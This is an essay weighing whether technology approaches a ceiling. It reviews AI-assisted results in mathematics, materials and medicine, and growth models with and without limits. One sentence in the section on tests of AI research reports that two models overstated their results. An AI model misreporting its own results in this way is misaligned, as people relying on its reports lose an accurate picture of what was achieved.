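The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with a sequence of richer number systems, which form grids in more and more dimensions, and projected the grids onto the plane. Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains that this was easy to miss because using more and more points from any one richer system gives the same bound as Erdős's. The improvement appears only if the systems themselves keep growing, so someone who explored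 in small steps would have seen no progress and had good reason to stop.

Computer scientists had built a theory on two supposed limits. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two of n places, and methods from 1962 take about n³ steps. After decades of only slight improvements, researchers adopted the hypotheses that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3. They used these hypotheses to explain why progress on many other problems had stalled, since a faster method for any of them would also give a faster one for 3SUM or APSP.

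In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the key algorithm, which they then simplified, strengthened and extended. The running-time exponents are now 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

Earlier researchers had proved that n² and n³ were limits for restricted kinds of algorithm. The new algorithm is not one of those kinds, so the limits don't apply to it, just as the single-junction limit doesn't apply to a tandem solar cell. Because the stalled problems were connected, the new algorithm sped up many of them at once. For the same reason, their shared lack of progress was closer to one piece of evidence for a limit than to many separate pieces.

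### Conjectures that nobody could settle

The 1939 Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn n numbers into n others using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The counterexample has three variables, so it doesn't settle the two-variable case. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude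 Fable with work that led to the counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for it that is strongly polynomial, meaning that it is efficient and its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The other is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's AI disproved in the same release.

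People had made some progress on these problems. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) solved the case where each row or column of constraints has at most two non-zero entries, and describes the general question as the ninth on Stephen Smale's list of problems for this century. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had made progress in February on a weaker version of the Hirsch conjecture.

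The oldest of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. In 1989 Brian Conrey proved that at least 40 per cent of these zeros lie on the line, and by 2020 others had raised the figure to only 41.6 per cent. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2 per cent.

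Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the Riemann hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". In November Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found, written as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

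Alpöge seems to have contributed substantially. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The share of zeros is useful here because its ceiling is known to be 100 per cent. Anyone who had estimated that ceiling from three decades of slow gains would have put it a little above 42 per cent.

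### Are the tiny gains first steps or last ones?

The advances differ enormously in size.

| Problem | Years open | Best result before AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices | 56 | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |
| Unit distances | 80 | δ shrinks to 0 | δ of at least 0.014 |
| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | unsettled | false for three or more variables |
| 3SUM | at least 31 | exponent 2 | exponent 1.9992 |
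| Shortest paths | 64 | exponent 3 | exponent 2.9995 |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming | at least 28 | special cases only | all cases |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | 41.6% of zeros | all zeros |

The 3SUM improvement has no practical use yet. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the new method's overheads could easily outweigh that saving. The list would need about 10^376 numbers before the lower exponent halved the number of steps.

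Gains this small are what we would expect near a limit, but they are also common in first proofs, which aim only to show that some improvement is possible. The first number can be very misleading, as it was in the unit distance problem. In the nine mathematicians' simplified proof, δ was about 6 × 10^(−38). In the same month, Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step of the argument and raised δ to 0.014, more than 10^35 times as much. A 1984 proof shows that δ cannot exceed one third.

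The 3SUM and APSP exponents may also fall further. Alman and Vassilevska Williams already reach 1.998 and 2.998 with randomized versions that accept any real numbers. No known theorem rules out far lower exponents for algorithms in general, though a 3SUM algorithm must read all n numbers, so its exponent can't go below 1.

Multiplying very large matrices is a less encouraging precedent. Strassen's method has an exponent of 2.807. By 1990 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.376, but more than three decades of further work lowered it only to just under 2.372. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an attempt to lower it again, in which AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searches for better bounds.

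This slow progress reflects a limit only on the method. In 2015 Andris Ambainis and two co-authors proved that a broad family of refinements to the 1990 approach cannot bring the exponent below 2.3078. The true exponent could still be as low as 2, so a new method might bring large gains, as hollow optical fibre did after progress in solid fibre had stalled.

### Did the proofs combine knowledge that people held separately?

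If the burden of knowledge had held people back, we would expect AI systems to succeed by combining methods from fields that few people know equally well. The unit distance result fits this closely, because the question belongs to combinatorial geometry and the answer came from algebraic number theory, where the main tools had existed for years. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, writes that such cases suggest mathematics has missed out on some good work because of specialisation.

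Another of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the group would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so. Thomas Bloom lists what a mathematician would have needed: enough interest to spend serious time on the problem, a willingness to try to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in richer number systems, and command of the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would have met all four.

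However, all of Bloom's conditions except the last concern attention and belief rather than knowledge. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, knew the theory and had briefly tried to build a counterexample. He gave up on the kind that eventually worked because such constructions are intimidating and usually fail. He suggests that AI systems can spend longer on unpromising ideas without getting overwhelmed.

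The 3SUM result fits the burden hypothesis less well. Claude's algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published a year earlier. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are experts on this kind of method and had tried the same general idea with other identities, without success. The obstacle seems to have been the effort of finding the right combination more than a lack of knowledge.

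The Riemann proof may be the best example of the burden. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) says that, on a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in two deep areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 20 years to read at 50 pages every working day. A shorter proof may exist, and mathematicians have hardly begun to work out the main ideas in this one.

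All the other results in the table are algorithms or counterexamples, which a wide search can find and a quick check can confirm. Timothy Gowers was relieved in May that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture instead of proving it, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample without deep insight. The Riemann proof six months later gives less reason for that relief, although an expert guided the work.

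### How many attempts failed?

Companies announce their successes but seldom say how often they tried. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt each. That would be a success rate of 75 per cent if OpenAI had tried 500 problems, but less than 1 per cent if it had tried 50,000. Litt says the most productive approach so far has been to go through whole lists of problems and solve some of them. Wood adds that the published proofs leave out the times an AI system wrongly claimed to have a proof.

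One valid counterexample is enough to show that people had not reached the limit in the unit distance problem, however many attempts came before it. But without knowing the number of attempts, we can't estimate what share of stalled fields have a lot left to find, because the successes could come from an unusually easy minority.

The matrix results are a rare case with a full count of attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, beating the best known method for 14 and matching it for 38. People had therefore stopped short of the limit for at least a quarter of the sizes. For the 38 ties, the known method might be the best possible, or AlphaEvolve might have missed the same improvements that people did.

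Luck also seems an unlikely explanation for the unit distance result, because a second system reached the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the researchers already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem.

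AI systems have done much worse in some tests of AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

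In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests were small and didn't use the latest models, but they are good evidence that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to research where testing ideas takes many resources and results are hard to judge. They aren't evidence that AI research is running out of discoveries. In Epoch's test, the models failed to find a better method that people had already found. A model's failure to improve on something, like a person's, is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

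### From theorems to materials and medicines

A theorem can settle a famous question without changing what anyone can build. In November 2026, for example, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tao (2026) had written in September that an answer to this question would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate.

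Similarly, in linear programming, businesses mostly use the simplex method, which is nearly 80 years old. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), Huiberts says that the method has always run fast in practice, so a better theoretical guarantee may make little difference. Computers had already confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for more than ten trillion zeros, and anyone who needed it for a calculation could have assumed it was true.

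A working device is stronger evidence about technology because it also has to be affordable, last long enough and work under conditions its designers left out of their model. AlphaEvolve has produced something of this kind, a scheduling rule that Google DeepMind reported in 2025 had freed up an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is a small improvement.

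In materials science, AI systems have produced far more candidates than laboratories can test. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and expected about 380,000 of them to be stable, compared with around 48,000 stable crystals known before. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined the predictions and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Researchers still have to make the crystals and find one that does a job better than existing materials, so the number of candidates is clearly not what limits progress here.

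AI has gone further in drug development, where several AI-designed molecules have reached patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a drug target for a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule that acts on that target. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety.

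*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That is well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. With only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI had made it easier to design safe molecules but not yet much easier to predict which ones will help patients.

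## How would an economy behave if technology had an upper bound?

The economy's behavior under a technological ceiling would depend on whether production still needed people. If it did, incomes would level off soon after technology did. If machines did all the work, the economy could keep growing by building more machines until it ran short of energy, land or materials. Economists have also built models in which every product has a limit but the economy as a whole does not, and one in which technology levels off without any ceiling.

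### When machines do part of the research

In Charles Jones's model, machines do a share α of research tasks, while people do the rest and make all the goods. When technology doubles, each worker produces twice as much, so the economy can build twice as many machines, and research input rises by a factor of 2^α. But ideas get harder to find, so research productivity falls by a factor of 2^β.

On a steady path, the stock of machines grows as fast as output, which is proportional to A × L, where L is the population. Putting this into the idea production function gives

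growth rate of A = constant × L × A^(−(β − α)).

For the growth rate to stay constant, L has to grow β − α times as fast as A. If the population grows at rate n, then

growth rate of A = n / (β − α).

The table shows the result when the population grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Share of research tasks that machines do (α) | Growth if β = 2/3 | Growth if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| 1/3 | 3% | 0.38% |
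| 1/2 | 6% | 0.40% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.42% |
| more than 2/3 | explodes | at least 0.43% |
| 1 | explodes | 0.50% |

If β is 2/3, technology would become infinite in finite time once machines do more than two thirds of the research. This is impossible if there is a best attainable level Ā, so technology would instead reach Ā in finite time and stop improving.

With β at 3, roughly the US figure, even fully automating research raises long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year. Each doubling of technology cuts research productivity to an eighth but only doubles the number of research machines. At that rate of growth, technology would take about 460 years to reach a ceiling ten times its present level.

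Jones also points out that computers, lasers and other tools have been automating research tasks for a century without speeding up American growth. Growth might have slowed without these tools, or the tasks that people still do might have limited how much the tools could help.

At the ceiling, people in this model still make all the goods, so output per person stays constant. If production also uses capital, incomes rise a little further before levelling off. Suppose that TFP had been growing by 1 per cent a year before the ceiling, the population keeps growing by 1 per cent, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With the formula for output from the first section and a constant investment rate, output per person rises by another 12 per cent as capital builds up.

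### When machines also make the goods

Growth explodes for any value of β once machines can make everything, including more machines. Output is then A × K, where K is the number of machines. If the economy invests a constant share s of output and machines never wear out,

growth rate of K = s × A.

If a constant share of the machines does research,

growth rate of A = c × K × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. Machines now multiply even while technology stands still, so research effort keeps growing however hard ideas become to find. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that K eventually becomes proportional to A^(β + 1). Substituting that into the second equation gives

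growth rate of A = s × A / (β + 1).

Each doubling of technology therefore doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. A higher β slows the process but can't prevent the explosion.

Suppose β is 3 and the number of machines is initially growing by 10 per cent a year, so that technology is growing by 2.5 per cent. The first doubling of technology takes 20 years, the second 10 and the third 5. Technology would become infinite in year 40 if it had no ceiling, but a ceiling at eight times the starting level stops its growth in year 35.

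Just before technology reaches its upper bound, it is growing at 20 per cent a year and the number of machines at 80 per cent, so output is growing at 100 per cent. Just after, technology has stopped growing but the number of machines is still growing at 80 per cent, so economic growth has fallen by only a fifth.

Jones describes this last stage as the classic "AK" model of growth theory, in which output is Ā × K and grows only because machines accumulate. Technology stops improving abruptly because the model assumes that the idea production function holds right up to Ā. If research productivity also fell as technology neared the ceiling, technology would never quite reach it, but rapidly growing research effort would soon close nearly all of the gap.

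### Energy, land and materials

The AK model assumes that twice as many machines always produce twice as much, but machines need power, space and metal. In the example, the number of machines has risen 4,096-fold by year 35. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, so if energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 82,000 terawatts. Within another year, it would exceed the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth.

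Once technology stops improving, growth depends on how well machines can substitute for resources. If every machine needs a fixed amount of energy, the economy stops growing when the energy supply stops growing. If extra machines can partly make up for a fixed supply, each one adds less output than the last, so growth slows. Output levels off once machines wear out as fast as the economy can replace them.

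Jones likens the story to science fiction in which machines fill the universe as they rearrange matter and energy. Even that expansion would not sustain exponential growth, because the volume of a region expanding at the speed of light is proportional to the cube of time. The volume would be growing by about 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent a year after a millennium.

### Limits on each product but none on the economy

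So far the ceiling has applied to technology as a whole. Suppose instead that each technology has its own limit, and that each research programme costs the same and closes half of the remaining gap. The first technology starts at 1 and has a limit of 4. Three successive programmes raise it to 2.5, 3.25 and 3.625, which are gains of 150, 30 and 12 per cent.

The second technology starts at 2, below the mature one, but its limit is 8. Three programmes take it to 7.25. A third technology starts at 4 and reaches 14.5 after three more. Research productivity falls sharply within every technology, but the best performance available doubles with every three programmes.

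*Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young, 1993) models an economy in which workers improve through practice. They can learn only a finite amount about making any one good, but more sophisticated goods can be invented without limit. In one numerical case, a newly invented good takes 2.7 times as much labour per unit as the best mature good, but 63 per cent less once workers have learned all they can about making it.

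Real technologies have often started out worse than the ones they replaced. Young notes that waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48 per cent of the primary power in American manufacturing in 1869, more than a century after James Watt improved the steam engine. There is also some evidence that the gains from experience run out. Young cites a study of British steel rails that covered 50 years and found no clear effect of experience in the last 25.

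Growth in Young's model needs both invention and practice. If markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents anything, workers exhaust what they can learn about existing goods, and the economy stagnates even though there is no limit to the better goods left to invent. If markets are very large, invention outpaces experience. Growth then depends on how fast workers learn, and subsidizing invention doesn't raise long-run growth.

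Young uses the limit on what practice can achieve to explain why technology stood still for long periods before the modern era. China, for example, made almost no technical progress for about 600 years after the mid-thirteenth century, although its population grew enormously. If practice alone could raise productivity forever, the extra workers should have kept it rising.

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to firms. Each firm improves one product until, at a random moment, it runs out of ideas for it. The product then falls behind the average, and the firm eventually leaves the market. New firms arrive with new technologies, as makers of digital cameras did when film cameras had little left to improve. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the ideas for a product run out after about ten years on average.

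Improvement also gets more expensive before that point. With the values Aghion and colleagues chose, a product twice as good as the average costs eight times as much to improve by a given percentage. Economists who tracked that product would see research productivity fall steeply while the economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year.

The model fits the evidence on single products better than the evidence on the whole economy. On its steady path, research effort grows only as fast as the population, by 1 per cent a year, because it spreads over a growing number of products. Economy-wide research productivity therefore falls by 1 per cent a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured a fall of roughly 5 per cent a year in the United States. A long but temporary rise in the share of people doing research could explain some of the difference.

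New technologies keep restarting growth because Aghion and colleagues assume that each one starts at a fixed fraction of the current average quality, so it builds on earlier progress. If every new technology in the numerical example had started at a quality of 1 with a limit of 4, the best quality would never have passed 4.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that if new products started at a quality that didn't rise with the average, improvements would no longer drive long-run growth, which would come only from the growing variety of products. They reject that version because other research attributes more than half of US TFP growth from 1983 to 2013 to existing firms improving existing products. That is a good reason to think new technologies built on old ones over those three decades, but it doesn't show that they always will. The model therefore shows only that endless growth is possible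 even if every product has limits.

### Limits on the economy as a whole

Models with an economy-wide limit usually base it on physics or ecology rather than a shortage of ideas. *The physical limits to economic growth by R&D funded innovation* (Beaudreau and Lightfoot, 2015) bases its limit on energy efficiency. Research can make machines waste less energy, but only up to a physical limit, after which an economy can grow faster only by using more energy.

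Suppose output is proportional to useful work, and the average machine turns 40 per cent of its energy supply into useful work, while the maximum possible is 80 per cent. Research can then at most double output by raising efficiency, which would take about 70 years at 1 per cent growth a year.

The argument is weakest where it links output to useful energy. A better drug or a faster algorithm can be worth far more than the old one without converting energy more efficiently. Beaudreau and Lightfoot also observe that growth has been slower than in the years after the Second World War, despite three decades of rising research spending. But we would expect that if ideas were getting harder to find, whether or not there was a physical limit.

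The Dasgupta Review, a study of the economics of biodiversity that the economist Partha Dasgupta led for the British government, takes its limit from living nature. Dasgupta (2024), in *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, starts from what people demand of the biosphere, including fish, timber, clean water and the absorption of waste. Write e for efficiency, the output people get from each unit of these goods and services, and G for the rate at which nature can renew them. An economy can sustain its output only if

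output ≤ e × G.

Dasgupta argues that both terms on the right have a maximum, so sustainable output has one too. G has a maximum because the Earth is finite. For e, Dasgupta relies on an analogy with heat engines. Just as an engine can never turn all of its heat into work, no technology could process waste so completely that it made no further demands on nature.

The analogy shows that production will always need something from nature, but not that the value people can get from each unit of natural services has a maximum. An engine's efficiency compares energy with energy and so can't exceed 100 per cent, whereas e compares money with natural services. Dasgupta replies to hopes of a "weightless" economy that even miniature electronics contain materials and that people spend much of their extra income on material goods, which makes weightless growth look difficult but doesn't establish a maximum.

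In *Growth embedded in a finite Earth*, Brock and Xepapadeas (2025) limit only the biosphere's services. "Brown" research produces goods that use more of those services, and "green" research produces goods that save them. They derive conditions under which growth is feasible with no net impact on the biosphere, so a finite Earth doesn't by itself rule out growth. If output grows by 2 per cent a year and G is constant, e must also grow by 2 per cent a year. They disagree with Dasgupta about whether e can grow at that rate forever.

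Physical limits can also enter a growth model through the cost of producing renewable and non-renewable energy, as they do in Court, Jouvet and Lantz's *Long-term endogenous economic growth and energy transitions*.

An economy can exceed its sustainable level of output for a while, though it can't exceed the best possible technology. Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, cite an estimate that by 2019 humanity was demanding 1.7 times what nature could renew. People cover the difference by running down forests, fisheries and soils. Between 1992 and 2014, the value of buildings, machines and other produced capital per person doubled, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. GDP includes what people produce but not the natural capital they lose. Dasgupta (2024) also complains in *The Bounded Global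 Economy* that growth models generally treat human society as external to nature.

Dasgupta and colleagues calculate that efficiency, e, rose by 3.5 per cent a year between 1992 and 2014. To bring demand back to the level of supply by 2030, it would have had to rise by 10 per cent a year if other trends continued, or by 5.5 per cent if GDP stopped growing and the decline of nature almost stopped. They stress that these are crude estimates. The 3.5 per cent rate doesn't suggest that efficiency is close to a maximum. The immediate problem is that efficiency isn't rising fast enough to offset growing output and shrinking supply.

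### Levelling off without a ceiling

As we saw earlier, technology also levels off if the number of researchers keeps shrinking, even when ideas are unlimited. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario. If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta), technology approaches

A0 × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

where A0 is its starting level and g is its initial growth rate. The table follows the earlier example through time, with β at 3 and both g and η at 1 per cent a year.

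| Year | Research effort | Level of technology | Growth of technology | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 61 | 130 | 0.28% | 46 |
| 100 | 37 | 143 | 0.13% | 35 |
| Eventually | 0 | 159 | 0% | 25 |

Research productivity settles at a quarter of its initial level, whereas at a true ceiling it would fall to zero. Anyone in this shrinking population who resumed research would therefore make discoveries again, even though technology would seem to have nearly reached its limit, judging by the growth figures alone.

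The scenario is plausible. A stable population requires slightly more than two births per woman, and high-income countries averaged 1.7 between 2015 and 2020. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003, but by only 2.1 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. In Jones's model, a permanent slowdown of that size would eventually reduce income growth by the same proportion, 38 per cent.

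The world could delay this by employing many more researchers, since only one or two people in every thousand do research. Jones thinks that economic development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply the number of researchers by 3 or even 7, and estimates that this would eventually raise incomes by 44 or 91 per cent, respectively. Machines that could do all the research would have a larger effect, because the supply of researchers would no longer depend on the birth rate.

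### What would people see before the limit?

The models differ more in how they end than in what would be visible beforehand.

| Model | What is limited | What people would see before the limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, with machines doing all the work | The best technology | Faster and faster growth, even as research productivity falls |
| Young | What workers can learn about each good | Progress that fades on old goods and continues on new ones |
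| Aghion and colleagues | Improvements to each product | Steady growth overall, while research productivity falls within products |
| Beaudreau and Lightfoot | Energy efficiency | Slower growth unless energy use rises faster |
| Dasgupta | Efficiency and nature's supply | Growth that can continue beyond the sustainable level while nature declines |
| Brock and Xepapadeas | Nature's supply | Growth that can last if green research offsets its impact |
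| Jones, with a shrinking population | The total amount of future research | Slowing growth, with research productivity levelling off above zero |

Research productivity falls both in economies that are about to stop progressing and in economies that never stop. The growth rate is also a poor guide to whether technology is near a ceiling. In the fully automated economy, growth is fastest just before technology reaches its ceiling, while on the empty planet it fades even though most discoveries have yet to be made.

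Measurements that growth statistics leave out are more useful evidence. For Young's model and that of Aghion and colleagues, we would want to know how good new technologies are when they first appear and how far each can improve. For Dasgupta's model, we would track the condition of forests, fisheries and soils. Where the number of researchers is falling, we would need to know how much an additional researcher still discovers.
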